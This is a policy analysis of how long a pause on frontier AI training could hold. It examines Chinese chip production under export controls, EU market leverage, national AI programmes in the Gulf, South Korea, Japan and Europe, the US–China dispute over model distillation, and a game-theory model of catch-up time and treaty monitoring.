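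Much of that output depends on foreign memory. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory from 2025 or earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The remaining 750,000 use a slower type of memory that China can produce itself. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

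Large-scale memory smuggling would not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

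These percentages are small because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly. A 1% share in 2028 would still be about a million H100-equivalents a year, slightly more than Huawei makes now. One year's production could equip 40 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, with 25,000 H100-equivalents each, or perhaps 20 if Huawei's software wasted half of the chips' capacity. Export controls can keep China well behind a moving frontier, but they cannot stop it from reaching one frozen at or near 10²⁶ FLOP, so a halt would need China's consent.

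Smaller countries have no Huawei, so a refusal to sell would limit them to the chips they already had.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that China's economy was 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor shock as the US economy. It modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of the two countries, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. China's greater exposure gives Washington some bargaining power, but the figure covers the whole economy, including the cars and appliances that need ordinary chips. It is also only a ratio, so American losses could still be severe.

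Critics think export controls weaken this position over time. An essay in American Affairs argues that Chinese chip factories used to avoid domestic tools because foreign ones were better. The October 2022 controls took away that choice and, in the essay's words, "added rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts. Software may follow the same pattern. Epoch AI notes that controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei chips, and that these developers find faults Huawei can then fix.

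Huawei's sales forecast is consistent with this argument. The company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Nvidia's H200 shipments, meanwhile, had stalled awaiting regulatory approval. But Beijing also has its own reasons to favour domestic suppliers. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, described China as "aggressively pursuing" semiconductor self-sufficiency, and lifting the controls might not end that effort.

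McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. He and the critics may both be right, because they consider different periods. For the rest of this decade, the controls deprive China of far more compute than its own industry can replace. The faster growth of Chinese toolmakers would matter mostly in the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines. Withholding chips would therefore support a three-year pause much better than a fifteen-year one. A threat to cut off supplies also becomes weaker each time a government carries it out.

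### Access to the European market

The EU has no frontier developer on the scale of the American ones, but the American developers want to sell to its companies and 450 million people. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

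A fine alone would not stop a large developer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe at most $1.5 billion, enough to buy about 37,500 Nvidia B300 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each. Losing the European market would cost more, especially if other large economies closed theirs at the same time. If the EU joined an agreement, it could adapt its law to exclude any model trained in breach of the limit. Companies in states outside the agreement would then have to choose between selling to European customers and doing a larger training run.

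This pressure works only on developers that need the revenue. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home would lose little, and a military programme or government-funded laboratory might lose nothing. The Commission can act against the provider of an open-weight model, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

The law also largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could train a much stronger system in another country, keep it in-house and use it to design the next one, without offering it to anyone in the EU. Supporters of a pause worry most about this kind of development, and the EU's control over its market barely affects it.

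A developer's home government can do much more than a foreign government that controls only access to its own market. The National reports that a US order in June suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. If it had the legal authority, the US government could also order an American company to stop a training run, while the EU could only make the resulting model harder to sell.

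## New national AI programmes and how close they are to the frontier

Many other governments now fund AI programmes, for reasons that range from protecting military data to preserving a language. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, listed 185 such projects when it was updated in August 2026. The projects vary widely and include a 112-chip section of a French supercomputer, a $4 million cluster at the University of Cape Town and a $3.5 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These sums combine signed contracts with announcements, so they reflect what governments hope to spend more than what they have spent.

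A national programme's importance to an agreement depends on what the state would have left if it fell out with its suppliers. Some states would have data centres full of foreign chips, and others would have models they had trained themselves. Japan's best-known system cannot work without other countries' models. Most programmes depend on American companies. CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

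### Data centres in the Gulf

One of the largest projects outside the United States is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase, called Stargate UAE, will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are complete and entering commissioning, so about 4% of the planned campus is close to working.

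A data centre's power capacity gives a rough estimate of how many chips it can hold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and needed 1.9 GW to run them, or about 900,000 per GW. At that ratio, the two finished buildings would hold about 180,000 H100-equivalents and the whole campus 4.5 million. Newer chips would raise both figures. The two buildings alone could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks.

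The UAE got access to American chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. If it broke with Washington, it would keep the buildings, power supply and chips on its territory, but it would probably lose American engineers, software updates, spare parts and any prospect of new chips. It also has no frontier laboratory to use the chips. Its own Falcon models focus on Arabic, regional uses and small devices, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

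The UAE therefore resembles Corvania, the invented state with plenty of chips and no laboratory of its own, but it is much easier to pressure. It relies for protection on American troops, who use an air base next to the campus. An agreement could probably restrain the UAE through Washington if the United States joined, but would otherwise have little influence over the site.

Even the UAE's "sovereign" computing is partly under American control. The Abu Dhabi government's cloud already runs on more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to perhaps 10,000 H100s. The government's data stay in the emirate, but Oracle, which operates the cloud, is subject to American law. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take this cloud alone seven or eight months.

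Saudi Arabia is in a similar position with less under way. Its three announced gigawatt-scale sites add up to 3.5 GW.

### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets, including sites of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* explains that Iran regarded such sites as military because the Amazon infrastructure that served Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American forces.

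In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the site. Six people told Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Emirati officials have since been redesigning the project. The officials will probably spread the later phases over several sites instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. They are also considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned.

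Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, calls it misguided to treat the strikes as the end of the Gulf's ambitions. The two finished buildings are evidence for his view, at least for the first phase. The other 4 GW look less certain, and were already ambitious before the war. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the campus at full capacity could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand.

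According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the Gulf was probably never going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. The Gulf states produce only about 2% of the world's economic output, and energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Companies may plan data centres there partly to please Gulf investors, whose investments in AI have reportedly reached $300 billion. The war could reduce this investment, which would affect American laboratories as much as the Gulf's own programmes.

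Force could therefore stop a programme in a small state, and using it there would carry less risk than using it against China or the United States. But if a government responds to that threat by dispersing its data centres and building them underground, they become harder to inspect as well as to bomb.

### Planned sites and working ones

The UAE has far less AI compute than one published ranking suggests. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts it second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, and Voronoi, a data graphics site, repeated the figure as if the chips existed. The world total in May 2026 was only about 20 million. The same ranking credits the UAE with about 188,000 chips, so each would have to be as powerful as 123 H100s, while the average chip Nvidia is making in 2026 is as powerful as about four.

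The ranking almost certainly counts planned sites. It draws on an Epoch AI database of AI clusters, and the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) splits an edition of that database into existing and planned capacity. US clusters existing in July 2025 totalled about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and plans through 2030 bring that to about 41 million, close to the 39.7 million in the ranking. China is seventh in the ranking with 400,000, behind India. China's real total is several times larger, but little is public about what it plans to build.

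In the Federal Reserve's figures, all countries outside the United States, China and the EU together have about 200,000 H100-equivalents in existing clusters and would have 32 million with the planned ones. The database behind these figures covers only 10% to 20% of the world's existing AI compute, so actual existing capacity is higher, but the plans still far exceed it. About two-thirds of the 32 million is dated 2030, the last year in the data, partly because the Federal Reserve's staff assigned smaller undated projects to that year.

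Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that AI data centres worldwide will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. States outside the United States, China and Europe would have around 11% of global capacity by the end of the decade, compared with a bit less than 70% for the United States, about 15% for China and a little over 5% for Europe.

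The 11% forecast rests largely on announcements. Six countries account for nearly 24 GW of these: the UAE and India with 5 GW each, South Korea with 4, Canada with 3.6, Saudi Arabia with 3.5 and Brazil with 2.5. Since 11% of 370 GW is about 41 GW, all six would have to build everything they have announced, and another 17 GW would have to come from later projects or from places such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan. If only half of the 24 GW were built, and nothing else, the share would be about 3%. The forecast therefore seems somewhat high, especially after the war.

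On this forecast, Europe and the remaining countries together would hold about 16% of the world's compute, no more than the share now outside the United States and China. Even with their new programmes, these countries would stay roughly as far behind a moving frontier as they are now. Their 41 GW would still exceed the capacity of all the AI data centres in the world at the start of 2026, and would be far more than enough to reach the frontier if it stopped advancing.

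### Models trained at home

A state that trains its own models has the parameters and the people who produced them, and a supplier cannot take these back. South Korea produced the most notable language models in 2025 after the United States and China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that uses Epoch AI data, counts 104 from the United States, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from the United Kingdom. The models from outside the United States and China are mostly small, so they account for very little of the world's frontier training compute.

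The training run for A.X K1 was small by frontier standards. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, trained the model from scratch with government support, using up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

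That is twice the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and a phone company has already reached it with a modest cluster. The run used only a fiftieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, so a factor of 50 is a lag of two and a half to three years in compute. The lag in ability is probably shorter, because SK Telecom could use better methods than the leaders had when they were training at that scale.

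SK Telecom bought the chips itself, and the size of the government's contribution is not public. Nobody abroad can switch A.X K1 off, because SK Telecom owns the chips and anyone can download the parameters for free. The US government could block sales of the chips needed for a larger successor, but South Korea makes most of the memory in those chips and could retaliate.

European and Canadian developers have similar independence. Mistral, in France, publishes open-weight models that customers can run without sending data to an American company. Canada's Cohere sells its Command A+ models to businesses that want to run them privately, and it recently made a deal with the German developer Aleph Alpha. Domyn, in Milan, worked with Nvidia on the Colosseum supercomputer and in June 2026 announced Europa, an open model for all 24 official EU languages. Domyn describes Europa as a frontier model,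 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, but its announcement is not evidence that Europa is one.

Europe will probably have about 2 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2026, according to Europe 2031, and about 21 GW by 2031 if companies build most of what they have announced. France would hold 37% of the 2031 capacity. Much of this capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers, and Mistral or Domyn would have to compete for it.

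The gap between these developers and the frontier is hard to estimate. Axios calls Mistral Europe's best answer to the American and Chinese companies and describes the South Korean and Emirati models as top-tier, but gives no scores for any of them. CNAS, relying on a public leaderboard, finds that American and Chinese companies made virtually all of the highest-ranked models. The best open Chinese model trails the frontier by six or seven months in computer security, so a developer that ranks below the Chinese ones is probably further behind. A.X K1's training compute suggests a gap of two or three years at most.

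India has announced as much capacity as the UAE, across three sites, but neither country has a model near the frontier. According to CNAS, 21 government-backed projects worldwide were training models from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, and all were below the frontier. Most other countries adapt an open-weight model to local needs.

### Sakana's use of other developers' models

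Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with founders from Google, tried to reach the frontier without training a frontier model. In June 2026 it launched Fugu Ultra, an orchestrator, which passes work to whichever other model suits it. It uses publicly available models, many of them from American laboratories. Sakana says Fugu Ultra can match Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cyberattacks at the time, and offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

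The timing made the second claim attractive. About two weeks before Axios reported on Fugu Ultra, the American export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone. Japanese companies that relied on either model lost access at once, while a company using Fugu Ultra could have switched to a different underlying model.

This protects a customer against losing one American model, but not all of them. If Washington ordered every American developer to stop serving Japan, Fugu Ultra could direct only open-weight models and any Japanese or Chinese services, and its performance would probably fall to near that of the best of these. Sakana controls how the system chooses between models, but most of the system's ability comes from models that other companies control. A break with its suppliers would therefore leave Japan with less than South Korea, even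 though Fugu Ultra may well be the stronger product today. Japan also has its own models, such as Preferred Networks' PLaMo, which companies use in finance, health care and manufacturing.

A training threshold would not cover orchestration, because Sakana's method doesn't require a large training run. If existing models can do things together that none of them can do alone, capability would keep rising under a halt wherever people still had access to the models. How far it could rise is unknown, but if Sakana's claim about Mythos is right, the gain is already roughly as large as the difference between a generally available model and a restricted one.

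### One project for the middle powers

Middle powers could also pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, describes how they would build frontier models together. Its case for pooling starts with training costs, which are the same whether one country uses the model or ten do, while the cost of running a model grows with the number of users. Ten governments that trained one model together would each pay a tenth of the training bill.

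Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in return. Most of the work would happen at a few core sites, because talented people are more productive together and chips train models somewhat better when concentrated than when scattered. Member governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers, in the hope of avoiding the delays seen in other international projects. The memo cites precedents including Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

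The memo says that current training costs are within reach of such a group and gives these projections:

| Year | Cost of the leading training run | Cost of the leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

On these numbers, the claim is correct. The EU alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, enough to pay for the 2027 cluster and several training runs on it. The projections may be too low, as the memo acknowledges in its notes, which cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

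However, the cost of one training run understates what it takes to compete. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about 45 times the projected cost of that year's leading run. A large part of the $50 billion pays for serving customers. Much of the rest goes on the experiments, failed attempts and smaller models that developers need to learn how to do the big run. The memo concedes that staying at the frontier requires all of this and that no single middle power could pay for it without something like a war economy.

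That seems exaggerated at present prices. Fifty billion dollars is about 1% of Germany's annual output and about 0.25% of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. But OpenAI's spending tripled in a year. If it tripled twice more, matching it would take 9% of Germany's output, or just over 2% of the group's. A single country probably could not pay that much, but a group could if its members thought it as important as defence.

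The result is similar for hardware. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If these chips were as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, the five sites would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, which would be at least 11 million H100-equivalents. The pooled project would then have less than a fifth as much compute as OpenAI, even if it got every chip in the five gigafactories.

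The memo argues that the project need not match the leaders' scale, because DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. The project could try methods the big companies neglect. This might work, but large laboratories can copy a published method and apply it with five times the compute, so the project would have to keep its discoveries secret to benefit from them for long.

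Recruiting researchers may be harder than raising money. The memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the hope is to "call home" many of them. But the 87 include people who left years ago and now work for American companies. Citations also measure academic influence, not experience of building a frontier model. The memo cites Meta as a warning, because the company had plenty of compute and data but seemed to struggle for lack of enough leading researchers. Meta has since offered enormous pay packages to fix this, and a project supervised by a dozen finance ministries would find it hard to outbid it.

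The United States would also have some power over the project. The memo recommends relying as little as possible on foreign data centres, but it assumes that the project can keep buying American chips. Members would own those chips, so the United States could slow the project's growth but could not shut it down.

### The likeliest third developer

If a halt froze the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP, South Korea would probably be the first other state to reach it alone. It already has a team that has trained a large model from scratch. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the run would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five or six times what SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. SK Telecom trained that model in 73 days, and could do the larger run in the same time with about 8,500 chips of the same kind, which need less than 10 MW of power. A frontier ten times higher would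 take about 85,000 chips, which would use a small part of the 4 GW that the country has announced. Allowing for experiments and mistakes, a reasonable guess is that South Korea would reach the frontier in 2028 or 2029. It could take several years longer if a halt also slowed algorithmic research and stopped chip sales before South Korea had bought what it needed.

A pooled European project would have the hardware to move faster. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, already has 24,000 chips. If each is about as powerful as an H100, Jupiter could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over three months, provided it did nothing else. But the governments would first have to agree on a budget, a site and a director, and then hire a team, so a first large model before 2029 would be quick for an international project. The UAE could overtake both if an experienced laboratory moved there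 and the US government allowed the move or could not prevent it.

While the frontier keeps moving, none of these states is likely to become a third developer alone. A pooled project might, if it included South Korea and Japan and its members spent on the scale of the largest American companies. Europe 2031 describes a future in which Europe triples its share of the world's compute to 15%, but it projects that most of the extra data centres would open only in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided to build them in 2026. A third developer is therefore unlikely to keep up with the leaders before about 2031, and it would need a good part of the chips that would otherwise go to American companies.

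## How long a pause holds against a state that keeps developing

China, South Korea or a pooled European project would catch up with paused leaders sooner if it could copy some of their work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them: inventing better methods, reconstructing the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Only inventing better methods can take it past the leaders, because copying stops helping once there is nothing left to copy.

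### What a follower can copy

Methods spread through published papers and gossip between researchers, and one success shows competitors what is possible. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Copying still takes work, though. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a lot for themselves.

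Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. At present, the incentives mostly favour moving to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that salaries for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A halt could reverse this, because a laboratory barred from frontier research has less reason to pay for it.

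A developer that publishes an open-weight model lets anyone download and run it. From January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 had a similar lag. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July and posted its weights 11 days later. Chris McGuire called it the best open-weight model in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, gives K3 a score of 158 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored about the same in early March, as had its GPT-5.5 in late April. K3 was therefore three to four and a half months behind, though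 the scores have margins of error of several points.

Copies of such models would stay in circulation after a halt. A state outside the agreement with enough chips to run one could then use a model about four months behind the frontier, no matter how weak the models it could train itself.

Distillation lets a follower learn from closed models too. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters reported the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for the answer to a hard question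 once and can then keep using it for training.

The smaller model rarely learns everything. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several smaller Qwen models. The largest scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, against about 72% for R1. The smallest scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller without closing it. A follower would probably still need large-scale trial-and-error training for its models to reason well in many settings. Leaders can also limit distillation by keeping their strongest models off the market.

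### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). According to the agencies, these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They used relays that hide where a request comes from, and saved money by sharing subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

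The Chinese government rejected the accusation the next day. At *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026), Mao attributed the country's progress in AI to "greater self-reliance" and open cooperation, and asked Washington to "stop leveling false allegations". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Prominent American developers do build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But the makers of those models publish them for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models'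 outputs to train competitors. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the foreign ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies.

Public evidence leaves little doubt that distillation happened, but is much weaker on how much difference it made. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four of the companies. SCSP breaks the figure down: more than 28 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and about 150,000 for DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's counts of its own traffic. By these counts, DeepSeek, which the agencies discuss first, was a minor user of Claude.

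Some of the agencies' details also look wrong or incomplete. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025. They also say that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. In July, before the agencies made this claim, AI researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had said there was a lack of evidence for it. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the five weeks between its launch and K3's release, so its outputs could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training.

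The timing also raises doubts about the American case. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024". China had therefore closed most of the gap by a few months after that date, and it lost ground over the following year while the campaigns continued. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

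An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their view fits the evidence better, though distillation could matter more now than it did in 2024.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present gap matters less than what it would become if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts a similar division into equations. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models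 a leader and a follower. The follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, his term for what it picks up from the leader.

Let G be the gap in capability between the two. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount, a, from its own research, and closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap through diffusion. Its speed is a + δG. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

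dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The last term, δG₀/a, compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Gan calls it u. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u)

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and has been keeping pace. Its own research provides a fifth of its speed and diffusion four-fifths, so u = 4. If the leader had kept going, the follower would have reached the leader's present level in six months. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy each month, so it slows down. Halfway across the gap, diffusion provides half of what it did, and the follower moves at three-fifths of its original speed. Just before it draws level, it moves at a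 fifth of its original speed. It covers the first half of the gap in a little under four months and the second half in a little over eight, so it takes about 12 months to catch up.

The ratio of the catch-up time to the original lag is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, which is about 2 when u = 4. If the follower copied nothing, the ratio would be 1, so a six-month lag would take six months to close.

Gan took the assumption of 12 months from the AI Futures Project, along with a lag of four to eight months, and worked out how much diffusion those numbers imply. Diffusion would have to provide about 80% of the follower's progress if the lag is six months, 94% if it is four, and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the true share. The assumed lag is realistic, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

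The more China depends on copying through distillation, the longer the United States could pause before China caught up. If half of China's progress came from its own research, a six-month lag would take just over eight months to close instead of 12. An American official who believes that distillation explains most of China's progress should therefore worry less about a short American pause than one who accepts Beijing's account of self-reliance.

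Reducing what the follower can copy would give a halted leader more time. In the full version of Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Gan does not examine the cost or feasibility of these changes. The American agencies recommend watching for unusual accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. None of these measures would affect open-weight models.

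A leader that slows down without stopping keeps some lead indefinitely, as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With Gan's numbers, that takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with the half it uses for capability research at full speed. This supports Parrack's argument that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. At that minimum pace, though, the lead shrinks to almost nothing, and the leader would have no time to respond if the follower suddenly sped up.

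### When both countries pause and one may cheat

A joint pause stops a follower from developing AI openly, but a follower could still do so in secret. Gan supposes that the United States and China, or a similar leader and follower, both stop capability research for 36 months. Their companies keep installing chips, so compute doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns to compute, research capacity doubles only once a year.

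The follower's catch-up time is now also the leader's response window, the time the leader has to detect a secret advance and restart before it is overtaken. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months. A secret programme that begins a year later starts from the same capability but with twice the research capacity, so it needs only 8.61 months to catch up. One that begins after two years needs 5.74 months. An observer comparing the two countries' models would not detect the shrinking window, because the models would show no change.

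Whether the agreement survives depends on what each government expects to gain by cheating. Gan gives each outcome a value, on a scale where survival is worth 1 and full control over the future is worth another 4:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

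These values combine the chance of catastrophe with the costs of each policy. If both countries pause, for example, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, each gets half the control, and pausing costs 0.2. That gives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40% and development costs 0.8. Each government would prefer to be the only one advancing, so a promise to pause is not enough.

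Monitoring can change this. Its intensity, m, is the average number of findings a month that it would produce if someone cheated. The chance that a cheat escapes notice throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheat who escapes gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ξ/w, with ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

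This is the deterrence bound. ξ measures the temptation to cheat, and a shorter window requires more monitoring to offset the same temptation.

Monitoring also costs money, and either country can refuse to sign. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring intensity (m) costs each country 27 on the same scale, so neither will accept an m above the participation bound of 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

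An agreement can hold only while both conditions are met, which requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's window falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause:

| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, findings a month | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
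| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the two countries could still deter each other, but the monitoring would cost so much that both would prefer racing, which is worth 1.0.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart, and the model would no longer apply. Doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting. Delay would also shorten cooperation, which would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a finding.

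The countries could also agree to do the same safety research and to verify it along with the pause. In Gan's example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperating more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement holds until month 25.5.

In this model, the window shortens only because compute grows. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would stay at 12 months. Slower growth would also leave a longer window, and Gan's doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, is faster than the recent growth in chip sales of about 2.5-fold a year. The model leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten the window much as more chips would.

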